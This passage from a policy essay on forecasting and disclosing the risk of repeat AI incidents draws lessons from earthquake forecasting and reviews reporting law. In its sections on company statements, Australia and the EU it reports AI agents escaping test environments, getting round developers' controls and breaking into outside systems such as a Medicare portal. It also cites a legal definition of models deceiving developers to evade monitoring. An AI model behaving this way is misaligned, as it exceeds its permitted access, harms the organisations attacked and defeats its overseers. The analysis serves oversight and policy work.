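The same danger seems greater when the estimate covers a longer period. In the 1970s the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told some drivers their chance of dying in a crash on a single trip, about 1 in 3.5 million, and told others their chance over a lifetime of driving, about 1 in 100. In the second group, 39% said they expected to wear a seat belt more often, compared with 10% in the first.

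A forecaster could frighten people by giving the risk over a year, or calm them by giving it over a day. Reporting the risk over the same set of time windows after every incident, as USGS does after earthquakes, removes the temptation.

People also misjudge when an event is likely to happen within a forecast window. Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2014), in *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, asked scientists and non-scientists to read forecasts for periods of under a week and judge the chance of an eruption at different points in them. Both groups thought an eruption was less likely today than towards the end of the period. Changing "in the next" to "within the next" did not help, although it had helped in earlier research on ten-year windows.

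After an earthquake, the risk of aftershocks is highest at the start and then falls. Under Reasenberg and Jones's generic formula for California, about 35% of the risk in a forecast for days 1 to 8 comes in the first 24 hours and 6% in the last 24. People who expect the danger to build up through the week will be least careful at the start, when the risk is highest. When excess risk is falling quickly, the forecaster should give a separate figure for the first day, or write "about a third of this risk comes before noon tomorrow". If the risk comes from an unrepaired flaw, it stays level, and the forecaster should say so.

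### Words in place of numbers

Even the people who write a phrase can disagree about what it means. In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, though they had all agreed on the wording.

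Defining probability terms only partly prevents misreading. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns a numerical range to each of its terms, so that "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" below 10%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested sentences from the panel's reports on samples from 24 countries. People read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, but less so when the sentence itself included the numerical range.

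Words are also too coarse to describe the risk of rare incidents. The panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything up to 1%, so a laboratory using this scale could describe the risk with the same words before an incident and after a tenfold rise. At this end of the scale, words are useful alongside a number but cannot replace it.

### Ranges and maps

Forecasters sometimes leave out the uncertainty in an estimate because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Giving a range with a number reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly. Describing the uncertainty in words, such as by adding that the figure could be somewhat higher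 or lower, reduced trust more. The experiments used topics such as unemployment and migration, not emergencies, but the results are a good reason to include the range.

How forecasters draw the range also matters. *Effective uncertainty visualization for aftershock forecast maps* (Schneider et al., 2022) used an online experiment to compare three ways of showing it. One placed a map of the uncertainty beside the forecast map, one faded the colours where the forecast was uncertain, and one showed two maps with the lowest and highest plausible numbers of aftershocks. All three worked equally well for places where the forecast was clear. The pair of maps was much better at showing people where few aftershocks were forecast but many were still possible.

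A serious AI incident is nearly always a possible surprise of this kind. Location matters less for AI than for earthquakes, so a table would probably work better than a map, with one row for each type of system and columns for the low, central and high estimates.

### What AI companies and governments told the public

None of these experiments involved AI, but we can check the companies' statements for the same elements. On 21 July, in its first account of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI (2026) said it expected such incidents "to become more commonplace" as models with hacking skills spread. On 26 August, it called the intrusion a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and said many other companies' models, including open-source ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities".

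The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had already issued a similar warning in June. CyberScoop reports that the agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its model Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

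The December statements are about a discovery rather than an incident, but they raise the same problem of wording. AI companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On 2 December three US government bodies said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" (Anthropic, 2026).

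| Statement | Event | Period | Probability | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | More break-ins by AI agents | None | None, only an expected rise | None |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Other models reach similar capability | "Soon" | None, worded as a certainty | OpenAI's own models |
| Five Eyes, June | Advanced hacking ability becomes broadly available | Within the year | None, worded as an expectation | None |
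| Anthropic, November | Unsafe high-stakes behaviour by one model | None in the rating itself | "Low" | Test results from earlier models |
| US government, 2 December | Threat to some cryptography now in use | "Immediate" | None | None |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Threat to the public from unnamed weaknesses | "Immediate" | None | None |

OpenAI's July wording gives the direction of the change but not its size. It would fit a rise from one incident a year to two, or from one a month to one a week. "Warning shot" has the opposite fault to "aftershock", because it suggests that something worse is coming. OpenAI used the phrase to mean evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions if safeguards are inadequate. People could easily mistake that claim about what agents can do for a prediction that they will do it.

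The August sentence about other models is a prediction in the seismologists' sense, since OpenAI attached no probability. It also concerns a capability, so to estimate incidents from it, a reader would need to know how many people will use such models, with what safeguards and for what purposes. A checkable version might read: "There is a 70% chance that, by the end of February 2027, a freely downloadable model will match GPT-5.6 Sol on our hacking test." (The figure is invented.) The Five Eyes came closest to this because they gave a rough deadline, though people could still argue about what counts as "broadly available".

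Anthropic's "low" refers to something more definite than the others do, and the company published results for comparison. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But the tests were designed to tempt the model, and readers cannot convert these rates into a chance of harm per month of use, so one reader may take "low" to mean one chance in ten and another one in a million.

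The cryptography statements depend on the word "immediate". The US government ruled out a threat that was both immediate and widespread, but not an immediate threat to a few systems or a widespread one next year. The companies' version covers only the public, while the agency addressed its call for haste to government networks. Hurrying can make sense even without an immediate threat, because replacing encryption takes years and an attacker can copy data now and decrypt it later. People who saw only "no immediate threat" and "immediately accelerate" had to work this out for themselves.

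Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people panicked because they lacked solid information, and calls panic an expensive way to carry out major upgrades. Geller (2026) quotes experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. A cryptography researcher told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the agency was "quite rare".

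The companies had good reason not to name the algorithms, since that could help attackers, but giving a time period would have revealed much less. The most informative detail in the joint statement is that both companies have moved up their own switch to new encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Readers can infer that the companies consider a delay of several years too risky and a delay of a few months acceptable, which the companies could have stated directly.

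### The parts of a complete statement

The evidence above suggests nine parts. Nobody has tested the whole list on readers.

| Part | What to write | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What would count, including anything more serious than the last incident | People assume that the next one will be smaller |
| Window | Start and end, with date, time and time zone | "Soon" can mean a week or a decade |
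| Probability and range | A central figure with low and high values | People supply their own meaning for "low" |
| Baseline | The figure for an ordinary period of the same length | A tenfold rise goes unnoticed, or causes needless alarm |
| Reasons | What happened, and why it changes the risk | People cannot judge whether the estimate applies to them |
| Assumptions about repairs | Whether the estimate assumes that a repair works, and how it would change if not | An announced repair looks like a proven one |
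| Advice | What each group should do, and what it need not do | People worry without acting, or do too much |
| Next update | A date, and the events that would bring it forward | People rely on rumours in the meantime |
| Expiry | When the estimate stops applying, and what replaces it | Silence looks like an all-clear |

The order should follow readers' needs, so the advice belongs near the top, as in the American template.

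### A specimen with a probability

Larch Systems is an invented AI developer. Two days before this notice, its agents broke into a hosting company's systems.

> **Risk of another break-in by Larch's AI agents, from noon on 5 March to noon on 12 March (UTC).** Another break-in could happen this week, and it could be more serious than the one on 3 March. A break-in means that Larch's agents enter another organisation's computer systems without permission. The chance this week is about 1%, or 10 in 1,000, but could be as low as 0.3% or as high as 3%. In an ordinary week it is about 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. If your organisation has given Larch's agents passwords or access keys, Larch asks you to replace them by 6 March. You do not need to stop using Larch's products. On 3 March, agents in a test got onto the internet and logged in to a hosting company with passwords that they found on a public web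 page. Larch closed their route to the internet on 4 March but has not yet confirmed that the repair works. Larch puts the chance that it works at 60%. If it does, the weekly risk is back to about 0.1%. If it does not, the risk is about 2.4%. These figures assume that Larch runs its usual number of tests. The risk is about the same on each day of the week. Outside testers are trying to get round the repair, and if they fail, Larch expects to lower the weekly figure to about 0.2%. Larch will update this notice at noon on 9 March, or within two hours of learning of another break-in. The estimate expires at noon on 12 March, and Larch will publish a new one by then even if nothing has changed.

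The central figure is the weighted average of the two cases, 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2.4%, or about 1%. The 0.2% figure assumes the testers would find nine out of ten remaining holes. Larch could put this arithmetic on a separate page for specialists, as USGS does with its model settings.

The notice leaves out the word "tenfold" because readers can see the rise from the two figures. It also avoids "contained" and "resolved", which would hide the 40% chance that the repair has failed. A laboratory's lawyers might object to publishing that chance, but without it customers could not tell this notice from one about a repair that outside testers had already checked.

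### A specimen without a number

Sometimes no honest calculation is possible. Alder Labs, also invented, has discovered that someone copied one of its models.

> **Theft of an Alder model: risk from noon on 9 June to noon on 16 June (UTC).** Alder Labs cannot give a probability that the stolen model will cause serious harm this week, meaning a break-in that shuts down an organisation's services or exposes its customers' data. This does not mean that the risk is low. Alder believes that the risk is higher than before the theft but does not know by how much. Organisations should install all outstanding security updates today, starting with systems that face the internet. Alder has no evidence that the thief took customers' data, so customers do not need to change their passwords. Alder usually estimates risk from the number of incidents per run, but it cannot do so here because it does not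 know who has the model, how many copies exist or whether anyone is running them. It knows of no similar theft to use as a guide. In Alder's own tests, the model broke into 12 of 50 practice networks when its safeguards were off, but most real networks have better defences. Alder has closed the route that the thief used, which makes another theft less likely but does not disable the stolen copy. Alder will update this notice at noon on 11 June, or sooner if investigators find the model in use. It will publish a probability once investigators can estimate how widely people are using the model. This notice expires at noon on 16 June, and Alder will replace it by then.

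Eight of the nine parts remain in some form, although the baseline is given only as a direction. The closest precedent is what Japan's weather agency does in the first week after a large earthquake. It gives a time period, the strength of shaking to prepare for and any similar past cases, but no probability.

A laboratory can also say "We cannot give a number" to avoid publishing an embarrassing one. Before using the phrase, forecasters should check whether they could defend a limit instead. If everyone involved would be astonished by a serious break-in this week, "below 10%" may be defensible, and it is more informative than no number. If some would put the chance at 1% and others at 50%, the laboratory can publish that disagreement.

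## Who should give the estimate, and how soon

In both specimen notices, the company that had the incident also estimates the risk of another. The company has the evidence but also the most to lose from a high estimate. Italy's experience in 2009 shows what can go wrong when the people describing a risk also want to calm the public.

### The reassurance at L'Aquila

In early 2009, hundreds of small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, claimed he could predict earthquakes from radon, a gas that seeps out of the ground. He had no official role. In late March he warned of a damaging earthquake at Sulmona, another town in the region, and none came. The authorities reported him for causing public alarm.

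An earthquake of about magnitude 4 struck on 30 March. The next day, six scientists and engineers met civil protection officials in L'Aquila for about an hour. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national civil protection department, had described the meeting in a phone call recorded by police as a media operation to reassure people. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi thought a large earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out.

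The public, however, heard Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, tell a television reporter that the situation was favourable because the small earthquakes were releasing energy. Seismologists reject this idea because small earthquakes make a large one more likely.

At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake wrecked much of the city and killed more than 300 people. Many local families traditionally spent the night outside after tremors. Relatives later testified that some of the dead had stayed indoors after tremors the evening before because officials had reassured them.

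Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and the six experts with manslaughter. In October 2012 a court in L'Aquila convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals and the reduced sentence a year later.

The trial judge convicted the seven for assessing the risk superficially and reassuring people without good grounds. He rejected the description, found in many news reports, of the verdict as a punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. No court decided that anyone should have predicted the earthquake or ordered an evacuation. The appeal judges held De Bernardinis alone responsible for the reassurance. The acquittals of the others did not show that the reassurance was justified, since the courts still held him partly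 responsible for some of the deaths.

Giuliani claimed that a large earthquake was coming, and the officials framed their reply around his claim, saying in effect that one was not. People in L'Aquila therefore heard two opposing predictions, but not the truthful forecast that was available, which was that the chance of a large earthquake was higher than usual but still small.

### What the commission recommended

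In their report for the international commission, Jordan and colleagues recommended that the public have open sources of information about short-term earthquake probabilities, and that this information be "authoritative, scientific, consistent, and timely". The officials in L'Aquila had authority, but their information was not scientific, consistent or timely. The claim about released energy was unscientific, and the television interview did not match the minutes. No official body was publishing earthquake probabilities when the swarm began, so an amateur was the main source of warnings.

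The commission also recommended that experts, including some who study how people receive and use the information, rigorously review and update forecasting systems. It wanted standard alert procedures so that the public and each level of government would know what to expect. All of this has to be ready before an emergency. No official body appears to have the job of publishing probabilities for AI incidents, so developers, journalists and people on social media offer their own assessments, much as Giuliani did.

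### When the developer holds the evidence

Italy's officials wanted to keep the public calm, but they had not caused the earthquakes. If a developer announces that another incident is likely, it may face lawsuits, lose customers or have to stop profitable work. The developer is also often the only organisation that knows how many agents are running, which models were involved and whether anyone has tested the repair.

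After a company discloses an incident, outsiders may have little information for the first few days, as OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July shows. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that it was still investigating. By the next day, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had published the exact date of the attack. OpenAI had not explained how its models had worked together or which of its controls had failed, and it had promised a technical report without giving a date. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for far more detail so that others could learn from the case, and John Schulman, one of the company's founders, asked for a detailed transcript. OpenAI published a much fuller account on 26 August, too late for anyone trying to estimate the risk in the last week of July.

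A developer can be biased without being dishonest, since people who have just repaired something tend to believe the repair works. It may even exaggerate the risk across the industry, because that makes its own failure look more ordinary.

Checking a developer's past forecasts against what happened cannot keep it honest, because serious incidents are too rare to expose a biased estimate within a few years. The forecasting body therefore has to be set up to be independent of the developer.

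### How Australia found out

The break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal shows how long a developer can take to tell even the organisation it has harmed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

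OpenAI sent the email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". Nobody at the agency noticed it until a daily inbox check almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not learn about the incident until nine days after the email. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the break-in before they were ready.

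| Stage | Period (Australian time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in had happened, but OpenAI had not recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI had told Services Australia, but the public did not know | 10 to 24 September | 14 days |

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and criticised OpenAI for taking too long to reveal it. Fischer and Presta report that the company later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

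The delay was discourteous, and it also mattered for the risk of further incidents. Services Australia could still confirm the weakness in September, so any other agent or hacker could probably have exploited it since June. OpenAI knew that the portal was at risk at least 29 days before the agency that could repair it found out.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second stage, since nobody can report an incident they have not found. Shortening the other two would take better monitoring and a government contact who reads urgent messages at once. Google's delay was more clearly the company's choice, because it had known of three break-ins for nearly two months and confirmed them only when a newspaper asked.

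### What the law requires

Four sets of rules cover the reporting of serious incidents involving the most capable AI models. The EU has the binding AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice. In the United States, no federal law clearly requires companies to report an agent's escape, so the reporting duties come from state laws.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline for the first report |
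|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
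| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

The deadlines in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with incidents, start when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then sends an updated report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California's 15-day deadline starts when the incident is discovered.

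California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one event. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This fourth kind does not require an injury.

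The Hugging Face incident probably did not meet this definition. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. The last category is the closest, because the agents did get round OpenAI's controls, but a prosecutor would have to show both deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, reports that Californian officials considered the incident below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the definition, so the faster deadlines in New York and Illinois will apply to the same very small set of events.

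Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. Fischer and Presta consider it arguable that the incident caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has stated in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI did have to report the incident, though developers may not have to report future ones. More detailed draft guidance on serious incidents from the European Commission (2025) does not settle the question, because it covers high-risk AI systems, not the separate duty for general-purpose models.

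OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but filed no formal report about another, known as the RubyGems incident. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that there was no formal report, but also that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. When the reporting threshold is unclear, a developer can report one incident and leave out the next.

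### The EU's investigation

Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by 31 July. Two days later, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

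In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarises that report and adds details from speeches by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but described requests to developers of the most advanced models about their security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

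The companies may have a defence, because some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, including testing. If they are right, the Act's reporting duty might not apply to the Hugging Face incident, which began in a test, or to Anthropic's three break-ins. The investigation is therefore also the first chance to find out whether the EU's rules apply when an AI system escapes from a test environment.

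The answers could help a forecaster a great deal, because the risk of another escape depends partly on a developer's test environments and monitoring. But the AI Office asked for them months after the incidents, and it is not required to use them to give the public an estimate.

### Whether any rule asks for a forecast

Neither the Code nor California's law requires a developer to estimate the probability of another incident in a stated period. The Code lists nine kinds of information for an incident report, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. The two that concern the future are what the developer intends to do and what it recommends that the authorities do.

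Elsewhere, the Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each large-scale risk, but they may answer with a word such as "moderate" and need not give a time window. They must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest risk level their models have reached so far. For this they may use probability distributions and combined forecasts from several developers. The Code therefore already accepts probabilistic forecasts, though of capabilities rather than incidents.

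California requires less after an incident. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Separately, large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and need not include probabilities.

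California's 24-hour rule requires a developer to judge whether an incident poses an "imminent risk" of death or serious injury, but the law does not specify how probable or how soon the harm must be. One developer might report an incident with a 1% chance of causing a death within a week, while another might report only when a death seems almost certain.

Legislators could require developers to include in the incident report the probability of another incident at least as serious within 7 days and within 30 days, with a range and the assumptions behind it. Developers that could not give a figure would have to explain why.

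### Four possible speakers

The affected organisation is sometimes the first to tell the public, as Hugging Face was, but it can rarely know what another company's agents will do next. That leaves the developer, a regulator, an independent panel, or a joint body.

| Who gives the estimate | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the logs and can speak within hours | Has an interest in a low figure |
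| Regulator | Has legal authority, and can require evidence if the law allows | May lack technical staff, and may want to avoid alarm or blame |
| Independent panel | Has the least to gain from a high or low figure | Depends on others for evidence, and takes time to convene |
| Joint body | Can combine evidence and issue one figure | May negotiate the figure, and nobody is clearly responsible for it |

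L'Aquila shows that a government may not be neutral. De Bernardinis worked for the state, and his department wanted the public to stay calm. The meeting also mixed the roles of expert and official, so people could not tell whether they were hearing the experts' assessment or the department's message. A joint body of developers and regulators could easily make the same mistake.

The best arrangement is probably an independent panel that estimates the risk and a regulator that publishes the panel's figure unchanged. The regulator can then add advice under its own name. California already divides earthquake work in a similar way. Because no panel can act within hours, the developer would still give a provisional estimate first, which the panel's would replace.

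The panel would need a legal right to see the developer's logs. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI let them, and a developer with more to hide might refuse. In the EU, the AI Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts is a natural candidate. It can already alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and estimating the probability of another incident would only modestly extend its role.

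Panel members would also need legal protection for honest mistakes. Luciano Maiani, the physicist who headed Italy's national risk commission, resigned the day after the 2012 verdict in L'Aquila because he thought its members could no longer give advice calmly. An expert who fears prosecution may refuse to give a number or may exaggerate the danger. The protection should cover estimates made carefully and published with their assumptions, but not reassurances that contradict the evidence.

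Any second estimate should come with an explanation. If the developer puts the weekly risk at 0.3% and the panel at 1.2%, the regulator should publish the reason for the difference, such as the panel's lower confidence in the repair. The commission's call for consistency does not require experts to hide disagreement.

### Near misses and independent investigation

A panel cannot estimate much from the handful of incidents that current laws cover. GovAI's brief proposes that developers also report near misses, and that the rules explicitly include incidents during training, testing and internal use. These changes would have brought in most of the 2026 cases and would give forecasters more incidents to work from.

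A wide definition of a near miss could produce a very large number of reports. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If one run in a million fitted that description, a billion runs would produce a thousand reports. For minor cases, developers could report monthly totals alongside the number of runs, and write a full report only when an agent gets past a safeguard meant to stop it. The Code already allows developers to report aggregate data on near misses, but only when they can reasonably connect the near misses with a serious incident.

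GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. EU rules do not currently require such investigations. The brief argues that the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because of their limited scope. An independent investigation would mainly help a forecaster by providing an outside view of the cause and the repair, which largely determine how quickly the risk estimate should fall. But even a quick investigation may finish after the most dangerous weeks, so a panel would have to begin with the developer's evidence and correct its estimate later.

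Two of the brief's less prominent proposals matter just as much for estimates. The first is rules on which data developers must preserve, which would keep logs from being lost before anyone knows they matter. The Code acknowledges that such information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of an incident. The second is more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, so for several days outsiders did not know which company's agents to worry about over the next week.

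The brief also suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which give developers some legal protection if they report early and candidly. These could reduce the conflict of interest, but they could also let a careless company avoid penalties by filing a report. A reasonable compromise would prevent the contents of a prompt report from being used against the developer, but would not protect the conduct that led to the incident. GovAI's remaining proposal is that developers plan how to fix failures, and that someone checks that they do and shares the lessons with the rest of the industry.

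### The case against early or public disclosure

The strongest reason for secrecy is that a public report may help attackers. If OpenAI had publicly described the weakness in the Medicare portal on 12 August, anyone could have tried to exploit it before Services Australia fixed it. California's legislature similarly keeps incident reports out of public records on the grounds that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response.

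This is a good reason to withhold technical details, but a weak reason to say nothing. A private warning to Services Australia would have helped the defenders without informing attackers. A public notice could have said that an agent had entered a government website and that another such incident was possible, without naming the site. Even that might prompt attackers to search for the weakness, so the affected organisation should usually get a few days to fix it before the notice is published.

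Early reports are also more likely to be wrong. An estimate that relied on OpenAI's incomplete shutdown of 23 July would have been too low until staff stopped the remaining model on 29 July. But waiting would have left people with no estimate for those six days. It would have been better to publish an estimate and state that it assumed the shutdown was complete, so readers could see what would change it.

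Companies may also report more candidly if they know their reports will stay confidential. Both the EU and California protect the reports to some degree, but this means the public learns very little in time to act. From 2027, California's emergency office will publish an annual summary, with the incidents anonymised and combined. This may help researchers estimate the base rate, but not the risk in the coming week. A regulator could protect the underlying report and still publish the probability that the panel derives from it.

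Fear of legal trouble is a weaker objection. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that honestly gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe would not have broken that rule just because a catastrophe followed. Neither rule removes the risk of lawsuits from people who were harmed.

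### A schedule from first notice to final report

The schedule below is an untested proposal. Where possible, its deadlines come from existing rules: 24 hours from California, 72 hours from New York and Illinois, and five days, four weeks and 60 days from the EU's Code. Each deadline is counted from when anyone at the developer has good reason to think its model was involved, even if the investigation has barely begun.

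| Deadline | Who speaks, and to whom | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Developer to the affected organisations and the regulator | What the agent did, what to close or change at once, and what is still unknown |
| 72 hours | Developer to the public | A short account, a provisional estimate or the reason there is none, and the time of the next update |
| 5 days | Developer to the regulator and the panel | A first full report, with the number of runs, the models involved, recent near misses and the state of the repair |
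| 7 days | Panel to the public, through the regulator | The first independent estimate, which replaces the developer's |
| Every week until outside testers have checked the repair, then every four weeks | Panel to the public, through the regulator | A renewed or revised estimate |
| 60 days after the incident is resolved | Developer and independent investigators to the public | The cause, the new base rate, and a comparison of earlier estimates with what happened |

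On this schedule, OpenAI would have told Services Australia about the portal by 13 August, four weeks before it did. The public would have heard by 15 August instead of 24 September. In September the agency needed four days to confirm the weakness after first reading the email, so a repair might not have been ready by 15 August. In that case, the first public notice would have had to leave out the website's name.

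Seismologists can publish an estimate much sooner than AI developers can, because their instruments record earthquakes automatically and their models are ready to run. A developer may need a day to work out whether its own agent was responsible for an incident. But OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face incident one day after its staff linked the incident to its agent, so the 72-hour limit is realistic.

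The first message should go to a person who can act on it, by phone as well as in writing. For the Medicare portal, it could have read:

> An OpenAI agent entered your statistics portal on 19 June through the public reporting page. We do not yet know everything it read. The same weakness may still be open to others, so please take the page offline until you have checked it. We will call again at noon tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing new.

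This message contains no probability. The agency doesn't need one to justify taking a statistics page offline for a day, because that would be reasonable at almost any plausible risk. A number becomes more useful later, when people have to choose between more disruptive measures.

Developers should be careful with the phrase "no evidence" while facts are missing. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that its agent had accessed patients' records. Such a statement is informative after a long review, but on the first day it might mean only that nobody had looked. An early notice should therefore state what staff have and have not searched.

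## Repeated warnings and alarm fatigue

If a panel renews its estimate every week, and several laboratories have incidents each year, people will receive many notices about events that then do not happen. After many such notices, people may respond less to new ones or start to ignore them, which is called alarm fatigue. Japan is the closest test of whether this happens when the stated risk is very low. Since 2024, its government has told the public three times that a huge earthquake was more likely than usual for about a week, and no such earthquake happened in any of those weeks.

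### Japan's three advisories

Japan has two separate advisory systems for megaquakes (here, earthquakes of about magnitude 8 or more). One covers the Nankai Trough, off the Pacific coast of central and western Japan. The other covers the Japan and Chishima Trenches, off Hokkaido and the north-eastern Sanriku coast. In both, an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in or near the zone where a megaquake could start triggers an advisory. The Nankai system also has a higher level, at which people in some coastal areas should evacuate for a week.

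| Advisory | Earthquake that set it off | In force | Chance of a megaquake within a week | Megaquake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nankai Trough | Magnitude 7.1, 8 August 2024 | 8–15 August 2024 | About 0.4% | No |
| Hokkaido and Sanriku | Magnitude 7.5, 8 December 2025 | 9–15 December 2025 | About 1% | No |
| Hokkaido and Sanriku | Magnitude 7.7, 20 April 2026 | 20–27 April 2026 | About 1% | No |

The 1% figure is based on earthquakes around the world. *Megaquakes along the Japan and Chishima Trenches* (2025), a public leaflet from Japan's Cabinet Office, gives it as "about one in a hundred" and cites two local precedents. One is the pair of earthquakes in March 2011. The other is from 1963, when a magnitude 8.5 earthquake struck 18 hours after one of magnitude 7.0.

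The advice is mild and doesn't require anyone to evacuate in advance. People should carry on with normal life, check their supplies and evacuation routes, and be ready to leave at once if they feel shaking or hear a tsunami warning. The leaflet suggests sleeping in clothes suitable for a quick escape and keeping an emergency bag by the bed.

The leaflet also explains that the advisory lasts a week because people cannot keep up the effort for longer, not because the danger then disappears. Officials repeat this when an advisory ends. Jiji Press' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026) quotes a Cabinet Office official telling journalists in April 2026 that lifting the advisory "doesn't mean that a major earthquake will no longer occur". On 25 June, 59 days later, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off Iwate caused damage and injuries, according to the Earthquake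 Research Committee's *Evaluation of Earthquake Offshore of Iwate Prefecture on June 25, 2026* (2026). The shaking reached the second-highest level on Japan's scale, stronger than in April, though the earthquake was not a megaquake.

### The arithmetic of 1% warnings

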